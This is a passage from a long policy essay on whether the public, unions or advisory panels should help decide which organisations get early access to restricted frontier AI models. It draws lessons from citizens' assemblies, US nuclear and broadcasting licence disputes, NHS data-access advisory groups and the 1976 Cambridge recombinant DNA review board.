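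In 2025 and 2026, many efforts to give the public a say were campaigns for citizens' assemblies that had not yet met. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, complained that the Paris AI summit had included very few public voices. The global assembly they supported was to start with climate change. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring such assemblies into international AI governance, was still designing them in September 2026. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that Microsoft AI opened its draft code to comment that month. The code's four constraints all concern the model's behaviour, such as a requirement that it never resist shutdown.

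None of these accounts mentions a question about which organisations should get a restricted model first. Most of the exercises took place before April 2026, and few people had reason to ask it before then. A full questionnaire might have included a question about access, but there is no sign that any of the results affected an early-access list.

Landemore's own plan is more relevant here because it would include asking the public who should govern AI. That question would be part of a worldwide consultation run through the companies' chatbots, followed by online deliberation and then citizens' assemblies. She acknowledges that AI models can distort the views they summarise, and that their values are often more extreme than the average person's. Using this method for access lists would also create a conflict of interest, since Claude might be summarising the public's views on who should get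 access to it.

### A board, a panel or reserved seats

An independent board with some public members could read confidential applications and meet at short notice, so it would suit decisions about individual partners. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what users may post, shows that a company can give outsiders real power. But somebody has to appoint the public members, and a few of them among a dozen security specialists might defer to the specialists on everything. The board would need a rule that technical members advise on whether an applicant can keep the model secure, while all members decide whose protection comes first.

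A randomly chosen panel is better suited to writing the criteria. Companies can't lobby for a seat on it, and its members have no careers in the industry to protect. Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Tang recommended random selection for AI governance in 2023, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. A panel can also take on institutional questions. Canadian citizens' assemblies have recommended a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

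*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a sensible division of labour. Assemblies are good at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and at judging afterwards whether officials kept within those limits. They are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secret information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits an assembly had already set. Similarly, a panel on early access to AI could decide in January whether harm to patients should count for more than the number of customers, and review in December whether the year's access decisions followed that rule.

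The third option is to reserve seats for patients' associations, consumer groups and similar organisations. They have staff, experience and some continuity, which a panel that meets for a few weekends lacks. Lagerspetz observes that organisations other than states usually represent affected people as groups, not as individuals with equal votes. There are plenty of candidates, such as the 28 organisations that asked President Trump to publish the federal framework. But few of their supporters joined to be represented on AI, and whoever handed out the seats could favour groups likely to agree with them.

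These designs can be combined. A panel could write the criteria, a board could apply them, and civil-society groups could give evidence to the panel and bring complaints to the board. If a developer would accept only one, the panel is probably the best choice, because its criteria would affect every later decision and it would never need to see a list of vulnerable hospitals.

### Participation for show

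IHRB notes that communities near planned data centres often say they were consulted but rarely felt heard. A developer could treat the public the same way when deciding who gets early access, by holding a well-publicised assembly and then choosing the partners it had always wanted. This would be worse than no assembly if it made critics look unreasonable for continuing to object.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for telling real control from statements of support. An organisation should name a person responsible for the decision, give a date, publish a number that others can check, and show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop. For a citizens' panel, the number might be how many criteria the developer changed after the panel objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather read an admission that nobody has stopped anything yet than a description of a process. Companies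 could still cheat by publishing an extreme draft to give themselves something to concede, so letting the panel write the first draft would be safer.

If the developer promises, before it sees the panel's criteria, to adopt them or explain publicly why it won't, people can hold it to that. Otherwise it can claim a public mandate for the criteria it likes and treat the rest as advice. The developer doesn't have to give the panel the final word, but if it doesn't, it should describe the process as consultation.

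### Organised groups

An open meeting on early access would probably attract security companies, cloud providers and campaigners, but very few hospital patients. Random selection largely solves this problem, but some self-selection remains. The 447 people in Taiwan came from those who had replied to a text message, and people who reply may be more interested in the subject or have more free time. Organisers can match a panel to the population by age and region more easily than by how angry people are about AI.

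Organised groups can also influence what the panel hears. A bank can send a polished expert, while a volunteer who maintains free software may not be able to take the day off. The organisers could pay for witnesses from poorer organisations and let panel members choose some of the witnesses. Developers would still have the most influence over the evidence, because they know the most about their models.

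### If the public says no

Many Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, carried out from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States. The figure was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that only 8% thought it was developing too slowly and 27% thought the pace was about right. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

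Other polls have found similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, with 16% unsure. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and a few weeks later found that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed. The questions differed, so these numbers don't show a trend, but the basic result holds across the polls.

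The polls measured views on the pace of AI development, not on who should get access. They therefore don't establish that a panel drawn from this public would refuse to give the model to anyone, as developers might fear. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still want hospitals to have the best available defence. About half of the AP-NORC respondents also said it was highly important for the government to promote innovation. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, warns that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals.

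In the same poll, when asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of respondents trusted neither to do a good job. This slightly weakens the case for leaving the matter to elected officials. But people who distrust both parties might also distrust a panel that an AI company had paid for.

If a panel refused to give any organisation early access, that wouldn't by itself be a fault in the procedure. A panel that can choose which three organisations get access, but can't reject them all, is in the same position as the New Haven residents who could only raise their hands for or against items in somebody else's plan. Seger and colleagues' argument that people might reasonably choose to restrict a risky model also makes little sense if the panel isn't allowed to refuse.

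A refusal would be less legitimate if the panel had never heard from the people it left unprotected, or if the organisers had filled it with opponents of AI. It should also be clear that a refusal only keeps the model from outside organisations, and that the developer's staff can still use it while everyone else waits. People who vote no because they distrust AI companies could leave one of those companies with more of an advantage. To avoid this, the panel would also need to be able to limit the developer's own use, which is a much larger power than choosing partners.

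Rival developers could also undo the refusal by releasing something similar. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare the race between companies and countries to a hunt in which everyone must stay in place to catch a stag. Each hunter would prefer the stag, but will chase a hare if the others seem likely to leave. They want a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to help assure everyone that the others are holding back. That is the right level for deciding the pace of AI as a whole, because a panel attached to one developer's access list can't decide it for the industry.

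A temporary refusal with published reasons therefore seems a legitimate answer for such a panel. The panel might allow security repairs but no other uses, or ask for a safeguard and review the decision in 30 days. A permanent ban would affect many people outside the panel's country and would be better left to legislatures or an international agreement.

### The public's three choices

A quick poll on the five applicants would probably favour the hospital group and rank the software non-profit low, since most people have heard of hospitals and few know who maintains the code in their phones. A panel with time to learn that a single repair by the non-profit protects thousands of companies might reverse this. The non-profit would then have a good claim to the first place, and the hospital group might get the second, on condition that a security provider ran the model for it.

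The bank and the utility would compete for the third. The bank has more customers, but a power cut can endanger lives, so the utility would win if the panel gave priority to severe harm. An all-American panel might still prefer the bank, because none of its members would lose power if the utility failed. Adding people from allied countries would make that choice fairer, though it would be hard to decide how many to add.

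The outsourcing firm would probably come last. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents wanted the government to give high priority to protecting workers, and a panel would likely ask about the claims handlers. The panel might give the firm access later, but only for security work. If the panel wanted to withhold access from all five organisations until the developer agreed to stop its own commercial use of the model, the developer would have to agree or explain publicly why it would not.

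## Whether outsiders have a right to be heard, as tested in nuclear and broadcasting licences

A citizens' panel on early access would meet only because a developer had agreed to it, and the developer could later drop it. People with standing are in a stronger position because they have a recognised right to be heard in a proceeding, or to challenge its result, even if the people running it would rather not hear from them.

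Whether outsiders should have a right to be heard on who gets early access depends on what kind of decision it is. Developers who choose their own partners treat it as a private matter, like a wholesaler choosing which shops to supply. Officials who approve organisations in secret treat it as a matter of state, for which they answer to voters at the next election. Supporters of worker and public participation would compare it to a licensing decision, in which the people affected can often take part.

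American courts considered outsiders' claims to a right to be heard in two disputes of the 1950s and 1960s, one over a nuclear reactor and the other over a television station. In both, a federal agency had given a company permission to use a dangerous technology or a scarce resource, and people who did not want to use it themselves demanded a hearing.

### How companies got access to secret reactor data

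The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge, kept most reactor research secret. Private firms ran many of its plants under contract, but none could own a reactor.

In 1950 the chemical company Monsanto offered to build reactors at its own expense that would make both electricity and plutonium, which the government wanted for weapons. Dow Chemical and the power company Detroit Edison made a similar offer. In January 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission responded with a programme for selected groups of companies. The commission would give some of their technical staff security clearances to survey its reactor work and report on whether their employers could build and run a reactor. By that summer four groups had agreed to do the studies at their own expense, according to the American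 Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Reactor Technology, 1950-1953 (Part 1)*.

Each group paired a power company with a partner, such as Detroit Edison with Dow. Physics Today's *Atomic Development by Industry* reported in August 1951 that the AEC would put off any further proposals because its technical staff and laboratories were too busy. The AEC ran a second round the following year.

The programme had much in common with Project Glasswing. The AEC held something valuable and secret, could supervise only a few outsiders, and admitted large companies that had approached it or already knew it well. In the late 1940s, Detroit Edison's president had led an advisory group that could search the AEC's classified work for commercial possibilities.

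Early access gave these companies a head start. In 1952 the AEC accepted a $250,000 programme of further work from Dow and Detroit Edison (Physics Today, *Industrial Atomic Power*, 1952). A year later it proposed that Congress allow private companies to own reactors. Representative Chet Holifield called this a giveaway and said it would mainly benefit companies that already held AEC contracts (Physics Today, *Industrial Atomic Power*). The AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, replied that companies would own only what they had built or bought with their own money. Both men had a point, since a company could pay for its own reactor and still owe its lead to what it had learned from the government. The Department of Justice (1957) later noted that contractors had gained access to much restricted data and acquired the necessary scientific staff during the monopoly.

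The AEC published the four groups' reports in May 1953, so other companies could learn something from them. All four groups thought a reactor making both plutonium and power was feasible, but none thought a reactor could soon pay for itself by selling electricity alone.

It is harder to establish what labour organisations said at this stage. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), one of the two main union federations, had a committee on atomic energy, and a folder at Rutgers catalogued under *Atomic Energy* holds its research and testimony from 1954 to 1957. In the late 1940s the AEC had barred two CIO unions from representing workers on its projects because it suspected that their leaders included Communists, and the CIO's president protested, as Time reported. No union belonged to any of the four study groups, and there is no sign that the AEC asked unions which companies to admit.

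Congress ended the monopoly with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. When he signed it, President Eisenhower said the provisions on electricity should eventually relieve taxpayers of the enormous cost of commercial development. To limit the contractors' advantage, the Act also made companies license certain nuclear patents to others for five years. This shared the benefits of early access after it had been given, without revisiting who should have had it.

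Outsiders had no standing to contest the 1951 selection because it rested on private agreements between the AEC and the companies, with no hearing to join. The 1954 Act changed that by requiring companies to get a permit before building a reactor.

### The unions and the reactor near Detroit

The Dow and Detroit Edison project grew into the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), whose members were 14 utilities and seven equipment manufacturers. In January 1956 it applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which can produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie. About two million people lived within 30 miles of the site.

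The Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine* (1961) recounts that the AEC's own reactor safety advisers were "at best noncommittal" about whether the reactor would be safe to run. The AEC nevertheless issued a provisional construction permit that August, without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. Within four weeks, three unions representing electrical, car and paper workers asked to intervene. *Atomic Energy Law-Atomic Energy Act of 1954* notes that they relied on section 189 of the 1954 Act. The AEC admitted them and ordered a hearing.

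*Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, Afl-Cio v. United States* (Edgerton, 1960), the appeals court's opinion, summarises the unions' case. They argued that the reactor was inherently unsafe with existing technology, and that an accident could injure their members and destroy members' homes and jobs. They also objected to the order of the decisions, because they expected that once PRDC had spent $45 million on the reactor, the AEC would license it to operate without proper regard for safety.

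Intervening gave the unions several things that an ordinary letter of complaint would not have:

- **A hearing.** It ran, with breaks, from January to August 1957, and members of the AEC's safety committee were among the experts who testified.
- **A reasoned answer.** The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958. The unions filed detailed objections, and the AEC had to reconsider and publish a longer decision in May 1959.
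- **An appeal.** They could ask a court to overturn the result, and did.

The Atomic Energy Commission first found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of the proposed type could operate at the proposed site without undue risk. After the unions objected, it issued a longer decision, which added that this finding was "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit". The commission also conceded that nobody had yet positively established that a reactor of this type could operate without a credible chance of a serious radioactive release.

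In June 1960 the appeals court ruled for the unions by two votes to one. Edgerton held that they had standing because the permit threatened them with economic injury. Construction alone would hurt nobody, but if the permit stood, PRDC would very probably get an operating licence too. He also held that the AEC needed a firm finding of safety before construction, and compelling reasons for putting a reactor near so many people. He cited an AEC study estimating that a major accident, though very unlikely, could kill people up to 15 miles away.

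The dissenting judge, Warren Burger, thought it was too early for the court to decide. He argued that PRDC had permission only to build, that its members knew they were taking a financial risk, and that it was wrong to assume AEC commissioners would approve a dangerous reactor to save an investment.

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 1961. It held that Congress had intended a step-by-step process, in which the AEC could accept a tentative finding before construction and require a definitive one before operation. PRDC was building at its own risk, and the AEC could not take the money spent into account. The unions could still oppose the operating licence and go back to court if they lost, and each increase towards full power would require another public hearing.

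Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented, arguing that once a company had spent millions, momentum would favour it, because "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The argument also applies to access lists, because officials will find it harder to remove a partner that has built a model into its daily work than to refuse that partner at the start. A right to be heard is therefore worth more before the first list is drawn up than at a later review.

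Accidents at two reactors bear on whether the unions were right. The first, at SL-1, a small military reactor in Idaho, killed three men in January 1961, five months before the Supreme Court ruled. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, Walter Reuther, president of the car workers' union, said the accident confirmed the unions' position and that the Detroit reactor was three hundred times larger. The Detroit reactor, Fermi 1 at Lagoona Beach, began operating in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant there, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt and there was no dangerous release outside the plant. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

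The accident shows that the unions' fear was reasonable, but the safeguards protected the public, as the AEC had expected. The dispute was part of the reason Congress changed the law in 1957 to require public hearings on applications of this kind, which may have been the unions' most lasting success.

### Listeners against a television station

Viewers in Jackson, Mississippi, began complaining to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) about the television station WLBT in 1955. They said it had cut off a network programme on race relations featuring a lawyer for the civil rights organisation NAACP, and put up a sign reading "Sorry, Cable Trouble". Others complained that the station broadcast arguments for racial segregation and refused time for a reply. The FCC renewed the station's licence anyway, calling the failures isolated.

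WLBT applied to renew its licence again in 1964. A national office of the United Church of Christ, a local congregation and two civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, asked to intervene on behalf of all the state's viewers. They had monitored a typical week of programmes and said that the station neglected black residents, who made up nearly 45% of the population in its main broadcast area. The FCC refused them standing because they had suffered no injury that the general public had not. It accepted that their complaints were serious, but renewed the licence for one year, with conditions, without holding a hearing.

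A unanimous appeals court overturned that decision in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (Burger, 1966). The opinion was by Burger, the judge who had wanted the unions to wait. Until then, courts had given standing in licensing cases only to people who alleged economic injury or electrical interference, usually other broadcasters. Burger pointed out that under the FCC's rule, an electronics manufacturer could contest a station's licence because it competed with the owner in selling appliances, but the station's audience could not contest it.

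Burger relied partly on precedent. Courts had already let coal buyers challenge coal prices and a railway passenger challenge segregated dining cars, so hearing from consumers was not new. He also relied on the nature of a broadcasting licence, which gives the broadcaster free and exclusive use of a valuable part of the public domain. He called the licence "a public trust subject to termination for breach of duty".

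The FCC argued that it already represented the public. Burger replied that this assumption was reasonable only while it worked. The FCC could not watch thousands of stations, and nearly a decade of complaints about WLBT had prompted little action. Rival stations might keep quiet, hoping for the same courtesy when their own licences came up for renewal. He wrote that viewers' help "must not be left to the grace of the Commission".

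Standing gives outsiders a right to be heard, whereas most of what AI companies now offer is voluntary consultation. Anthropic, for example, chose to consult software maintainers and the security industry before expanding Glasswing.

Burger's two opinions are compatible, even though he trusted one agency and not the other. In 1960 the unions were only predicting that the AEC would fail them, while by 1966 the viewers could point to past failures by the broadcasting regulator. Burger had also conceded in the reactor case that a large investment might subtly influence officials dealing with an ordinary commercial business, such as a radio or television station.

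Burger recognised only a limited right. The FCC had to admit one or more of the petitioners, but it could make rules about which groups were responsible and representative, how many it needed, and how to combine similar petitions. Burger suggested civic associations, professional societies, unions, churches and educational bodies as likely candidates. He doubted that huge numbers would come forward, because taking part was expensive and there was no money to be won. *Administrative Law-Community Representatives Have Standing To Challenge FCC License Renewal* (1967) explains that the court also held the FCC had not properly supported its finding that renewal without a hearing served the public interest.

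The FCC withdrew its earlier order and gave the petitioners a hearing, but in 1968 it renewed the licence for a full three years. The petitioners appealed again, and in *Office of Commun. of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969) the D.C. Circuit found that the FCC had in effect made the viewers prove their case, when the station should have had to justify its renewal. Later rulings collected by the legal database Syfert quote the court's conclusion that the agency's conduct was "beyond repair". The court cancelled the renewal. A non-profit group with black and white directors took over the station temporarily in 1971, and by 1980 a company with majority black ownership held the licence.

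### What gave them standing

In both disputes, a statute let people outside the licensed company take part or appeal. The unions qualified as people "aggrieved" by the AEC's order, and the viewers as "parties in interest". The laws are similar because the licensing provisions of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 were copied almost word for word from the Communications Act of 1934. Edgerton relied on a radio case when he allowed the unions' challenge.

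No comparable statute covers AI access lists. The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 disclaims enforceable rights, including "procedural" ones, so a hospital can't use the order to demand a hearing or a place on the list. The disclaimer doesn't cancel rights under other laws, and Protect Democracy is using the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't require requesters to show an injury. But that Act entitles people to records, with exceptions, and gives them no say in a decision.

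An organisation that officials struck off a customer list might also try to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge agency actions that harm them. It would have to prove that officials, rather than the developer, made the decision. It would also face stricter rules on standing than the unions did, because the Supreme Court has since required anyone suing in federal court to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. If officials used export controls, as they did in June, the statute authorising those controls would rule out most ordinary court review.

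PRDC needed a government permit to build, and WLBT needed a government licence to broadcast, so outsiders had a specific decision to oppose and a specific official to address. Broadcast licences also expired every three years, when viewers could compare the station's promises with its performance.

The White House denies giving approvals, but the clearance of trusted partners resembles a licence in that a partner apparently needed it to get a model early. However, clearance has no published term and no renewal. Early access to a single model may also end before anyone could review it. A review would be more practical for a continuing programme such as Glasswing or Daybreak, whose operator could be required to account for a year's choices before making more.

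The Communications Act required a hearing if a petition raised a "substantial and material question of fact", or if the FCC could not otherwise find that renewal served the public interest. A developer or official choosing early-access partners has no duty to hold one. The hearing in the proposed FRONTIER Act would be for developers, not outsiders.

Judges reviewed the record before the agencies, which could hurt the outsiders as well as help them. On appeal, the unions also argued that fear of the reactor would lower property values before it ran. Judge Edgerton refused to consider this argument because they had not raised it before the AEC.

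The viewers could compile part of the record themselves by watching television for a week, but outsiders cannot monitor an access list. While the government withholds the messages in which it cleared trusted partners, even an outsider with legal standing would struggle to say what was wrong with a choice that nobody had announced or explained. If Congress created a right to be heard, it would therefore need to create a duty to keep a record at the same time.

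### Private models and public airwaves

Burger's opinion also contains the best argument against applying these cases to AI. He contrasted a television station with a newspaper, which its owners can run as they please. The public owns the airwaves, and two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the government has to choose between them and can fairly ask something of the winner in return. A developer, however, has paid to train its own model, and nothing stops a competitor from training another. On this view, a developer that picks eleven partners is choosing its customers as any business does, and people who dislike the choice can buy from someone else.

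This is a strong argument about the first Glasswing list. Anthropic appears to have chosen those partners by itself, and neither case suggests that outsiders have a right to be heard when a company's decision needs no official permission.

The argument from ownership is weaker when officials share in the choice. PRDC's reactor was also private property, although the government still owned the fuel. The unions had standing because PRDC needed permission and its use of that permission might harm them. Similarly, a developer's ownership of its model may explain why it can refuse a hospital access, but not why the Office of the National Cyber Director can. A right to be heard by that office would limit officials' discretion much more than the developer's property rights.

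Burger held that viewers could not be kept out just because officials already speak for the public. Someone who sees AI access as a matter of state could still make that argument, because his case concerned television programmes and courts defer far more to the executive on national security. Burger also had years of evidence that the FCC was neglecting its duty. The trusted-partner process has been running for months, mostly in secret, so nobody outside can tell whether officials are doing the job well.

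The two cases also support different kinds of claimant. The unions objected to harm a permit might cause them, and their claim did not depend on the public owning anything. The viewers objected mainly to a station's poor service, and they could demand better because the station was using a public resource. The reactor case therefore fits people who might suffer from what an approved partner does with a model, while the broadcasting case fits people missing out on the model's benefits.

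In the invented example, the claims handlers' position is closest to that of the unions. If officials cleared the outsourcing firm for general use, the handlers could argue that this would very probably lead to economic injury, as Edgerton accepted in the reactor case. That argument would fail if the firm could use the model only for security. Most unions today ask employers to consult them, which is a different right, but a law modelled on the 1954 Act would let a union speak for the handlers before officials decided.

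The hospital's patients resemble the viewers, and a patients' association could represent them. Their claim would be difficult because, as the newspaper comparison shows, a restricted model isn't a public resource in the way a frequency is. They would have a better claim against Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, because it is a public programme with a public purpose. The hospital group could claim a direct injury if officials had struck its name from a list, but if no developer had ever proposed it, there would be no official decision to challenge.

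The foreign utility's customers would have the most trouble establishing a right to be heard. An American agency could choose to hear them, but the statutes in both cases protected the American public. The utility would probably have to rely on its own government to complain to Washington, as several governments did in June.

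## Whether outside participation costs speed, secrecy or good judgement

The unions that opposed the Detroit reactor waited almost five years for a final answer. Nobody choosing the early users of an AI model could wait that long. Developers and officials might also fear that outsiders would leak secrets or misjudge technical questions. Similar decisions that involved outsiders offer some evidence on these worries. In England, an advisory group with lay members reviews requests for patients' records. In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, judged whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could do a new kind of genetic research. In 2020, two American committees heard from the public on who should get the first Covid-19 vaccines.

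### Access to English patients' records

The National Health Service (NHS) keeps records on nearly everyone in England. Universities, drug companies and local health bodies apply to use them, and NHS England, which runs the service, approves or refuses each request. Before deciding, it sends some requests to its Advisory Group for Data, according to *Data Access Request Service (DARS)*. NHS England says in *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* that it set up the group after taking over the work of another agency, NHS Digital, in February 2023.

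Some independent members of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data are specialists in fields such as law, ethics, research and medicine. Lay members have been patients, unpaid carers or research participants, or have worked with the public, according to *Roles and responsibilities of Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members*. They speak for themselves, not for any organisation. The group's chair, Fistein, wrote in *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data* that the newest independent members all came through open public recruitment. NHS England fills the remaining seats with its own staff.

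Government guidance requires NHS England to seek the group's advice on specific requests, as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* records. NHS England still makes the decision, so this is only consultation, but it is much more regular than any AI companies have offered.

The fullest figures are for the group's predecessor, the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD), which had no agency staff as members. Its closure report, attached to IGARD's *Minutes of meeting held via videoconference 26 January 2023* (2023), records 1,719 reviews of applications in six years. IGARD recommended approval in 77% of them, often with conditions. Up to April 2021 it declined to recommend about 5%. It deferred or could not decide another 11.5%, for reasons such as missing information. Most of the rest were submitted only for advice or were withdrawn by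 the applicant.

IGARD's 5% refusal rate could mean that it scrutinised applications lightly, or that staff had already sent the weak ones back. The conditions it asked for suggest that members read applications with some care. When a multinational company wanted records to test its software, IGARD sought conditions to ensure that the NHS would benefit. At its last meeting, it considered an application from a London health body whose contractor had processed 2.5 million people's records in the Netherlands without authorisation. IGARD noticed that the official report of the breach was incomplete. It supported the application but asked for written proof that the contractor had destroyed the data.

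An earlier advisory group, which did include agency staff, reviewed 862 applications in 29 months and recommended 92% of them in its final year, according to NHS Digital's *Data Access Advisory Group (DAAG) Closure Report* (2017). NHS Digital almost always followed its advice. The earlier group counted an application as recommended if it succeeded at a second attempt, whereas IGARD counted each attempt separately, so these percentages do not show that full independence made IGARD stricter.

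IGARD's members received their papers on a Friday and gave their recommendations the following Thursday, but the whole process took much longer. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS Digital data sharing and access review* (2019) found that NHS Digital was receiving more than 1,000 applications a year. Up to May 2018 the median application took about 50 days, and some took far longer. IGARD acknowledged that by 2023 most applications took many months. Most of that time went on steps before the members saw the application, such as establishing a legal basis and answering staff's questions.

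The members added some delay. Applications they approved with conditions often had to come back to them, and IGARD accepted that this may have prolonged the hardest cases. The wider safeguards also hindered research. Researchers told the statistics regulator that getting data had become particularly difficult since 2014, when a review found serious lapses in earlier releases and the agency tightened its procedures. Every year until then, the agency had linked consenting participants' answers in a national health survey to their hospital, cancer and death records. Five years later, nobody had updated the links. The regulator thought the lapses had justified tighter control, but the tighter control held back research that could have helped patients.

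To save time, NHS Digital began in 2019 to let senior staff approve applications that matched an agreed precedent. IGARD later checked a random sample of 191 of these approvals. It judged that staff had misapplied the precedent in 52 of them, more than one in four, and its reviewers reported significant issues in 85%. IGARD had some interest in finding that its own review was still necessary, so these figures may slightly overstate the problem. Even so, they suggest that publishing good criteria does not ensure that staff will apply them correctly.

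During the pandemic, IGARD held an extra half-day meeting each week for urgent requests. Only three members attended, too few for a formal recommendation, so they gave observations instead. They got the papers the day before and couldn't review them fully. IGARD kept up with the emergency by reviewing requests less thoroughly, which may well have been the right choice.

IGARD's members judged each application on about ten supporting documents, such as consent forms and letters from ethics committees, and not on patients' records. IGARD published minutes naming the applicants, and NHS Digital published a register of the organisations that received data. The present group, the Advisory Group for Data, can keep some advice private. Its *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) record that it gave "confidential advice" on a plan for family doctors' data.

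This is good evidence that laypeople can review sensitive requests every week for years. But the agency meant to publish the names anyway, so it doesn't show much about whether laypeople can keep a list of names secret.

**Quality of judgement.** IGARD's members had half a day a week to read papers, which it estimated left 55 seconds per page. Lay members earned £350 a day and specialists £500. In total, IGARD cost just under £500,000 in its last year, or about £2,300 for each application it reviewed. An AI developer could easily pay for more reading time.

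Careful review beforehand did not prevent later misuse. In 2022 the medical journal The BMJ found that hundreds of organisations had broken their data agreements over seven years. GlaxoSmithKline and Imperial College London were among those with "high risk" breaches, according to Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022). IET's *Hundreds of organisations failing to protect patient's high-risk data, says BMJ* reported that none of the organisations lost access. NHS England can suspend access but weighs this against possible harm to patient care, according to its *Data sharing audits*. Justice Douglas had feared a similar problem with the Detroit reactor.

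### How officials can weaken an advisory group

The English groups also show how a host can weaken a body it must consult. In January 2023 a government department told a parliamentary committee that it had sent IGARD draft guidance on protecting patient data. IGARD objected that it had received the draft only the day before the committee published the department's statement, and had two days to comment.

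Advisory Group for Data's *AGD minutes 14 March 2024* (2024) record that the present group's terms of reference were still unsettled thirteen months after it began. An NHS England committee had meanwhile suggested auditing the group to ensure that its decisions were "not unnecessarily disruptive to delivery and transformation". The group complained that nobody had told it when its draft terms went to that committee, according to another parliamentary answer, also published as Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*.

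The Advisory Group for Data, which advises NHS England, now needs five members for a valid meeting, at least three of them independent. *AGD minutes 26th June 2025* (2025) show the group discussing some items without enough members. *AGD minutes 23 October 2025* (2025) record that it was at risk of losing its independent majority for part of that meeting. NHS England's representative proposed that one staff member should sit out any vote, and the group agreed. This was a fair solution, but it depended on NHS England's goodwill.

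Until late 2018, applicants who thought NHS Digital had mishandled their request reported having no way to raise it. IGARD published an appeals procedure in May 2019, more than two years after it started work. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes describe no outside appeal, but they have been running for less time than IGARD had by then.

### Seven residents and the new genetics

Recombinant DNA research combines genes from different organisms, often by inserting them into bacteria. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for it, and some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had issued guidelines with four levels of containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous.

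Cambridge's city council held two crowded hearings that summer. At the second, on 7 July, it voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less risky work could continue. The council later extended the halt by three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts, and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it.

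Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research, along with a few neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this because he expected it to create antagonism, according to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). He instead chose seven residents, including a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, although the nurse and the physician presumably knew something about infection.

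The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. It could ask for the designs of the proposed laboratories and take advice from officials and citizens, according to the same City of Cambridge letter. Most of the scientific argument was already public, so we can learn little from this case about whether laypeople can be trusted with secrets.

In December the members agreed that the research should go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the NIH guidelines and some stricter rules of their own. The most important extra rule, The Harvard Crimson reported, limited which bacteria and DNA carriers scientists could use in P3 experiments, so that any microbe that escaped would be unlikely to survive. One member, a former mayor, said the board had taken the additional rules from other groups' reports. That was a sensible way for people without laboratory experience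 to work, because choosing well among experts' proposals is easier than inventing a safeguard.

The council adopted the recommendations in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Cambridge's rules also required safety training for workers and representatives of laboratory technicians on the safety committees at each institution, according to the National Library of Medicine. The NIH guidelines had required neither. A process open to residents thus also gave a voice to the technicians, who handled the microbes every day and so were the people most likely to be hurt in an accident.

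The best testimony to the board's judgement came from George Wald, a Nobel-winning Harvard biologist who had been a leading critic of the research. Wald said the board had done a "highly successful job educating itself" and had "exercised sober judgement". His praise counts for more than a supporter's would, because the board had allowed work he criticised, but it is only one scientist's opinion. Cambridge Day also observed that the scientists in favour had the existing data and the more polished argument, and the polish might have influenced people new to the subject. The NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years as the research proved safer than many had feared, which suggests that the board was right to allow the work, though perhaps partly by luck.

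Seven months passed between the first vote and the council's final decision. The delay mainly affected researchers who needed P3 laboratories. With a model like Mythos Preview, a halt of that length would leave known kinds of flaw unrepaired while rivals built something similar. The board also had to decide only whether a type of research could go ahead and on what terms, and never had to rank organisations such as banks and hospitals against each other.

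Three former members passed on some of its experience after it ended. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reports that in December 1977 they advised a new citizens' committee, which the council had authorised to oversee the research.

### The first Covid-19 vaccines

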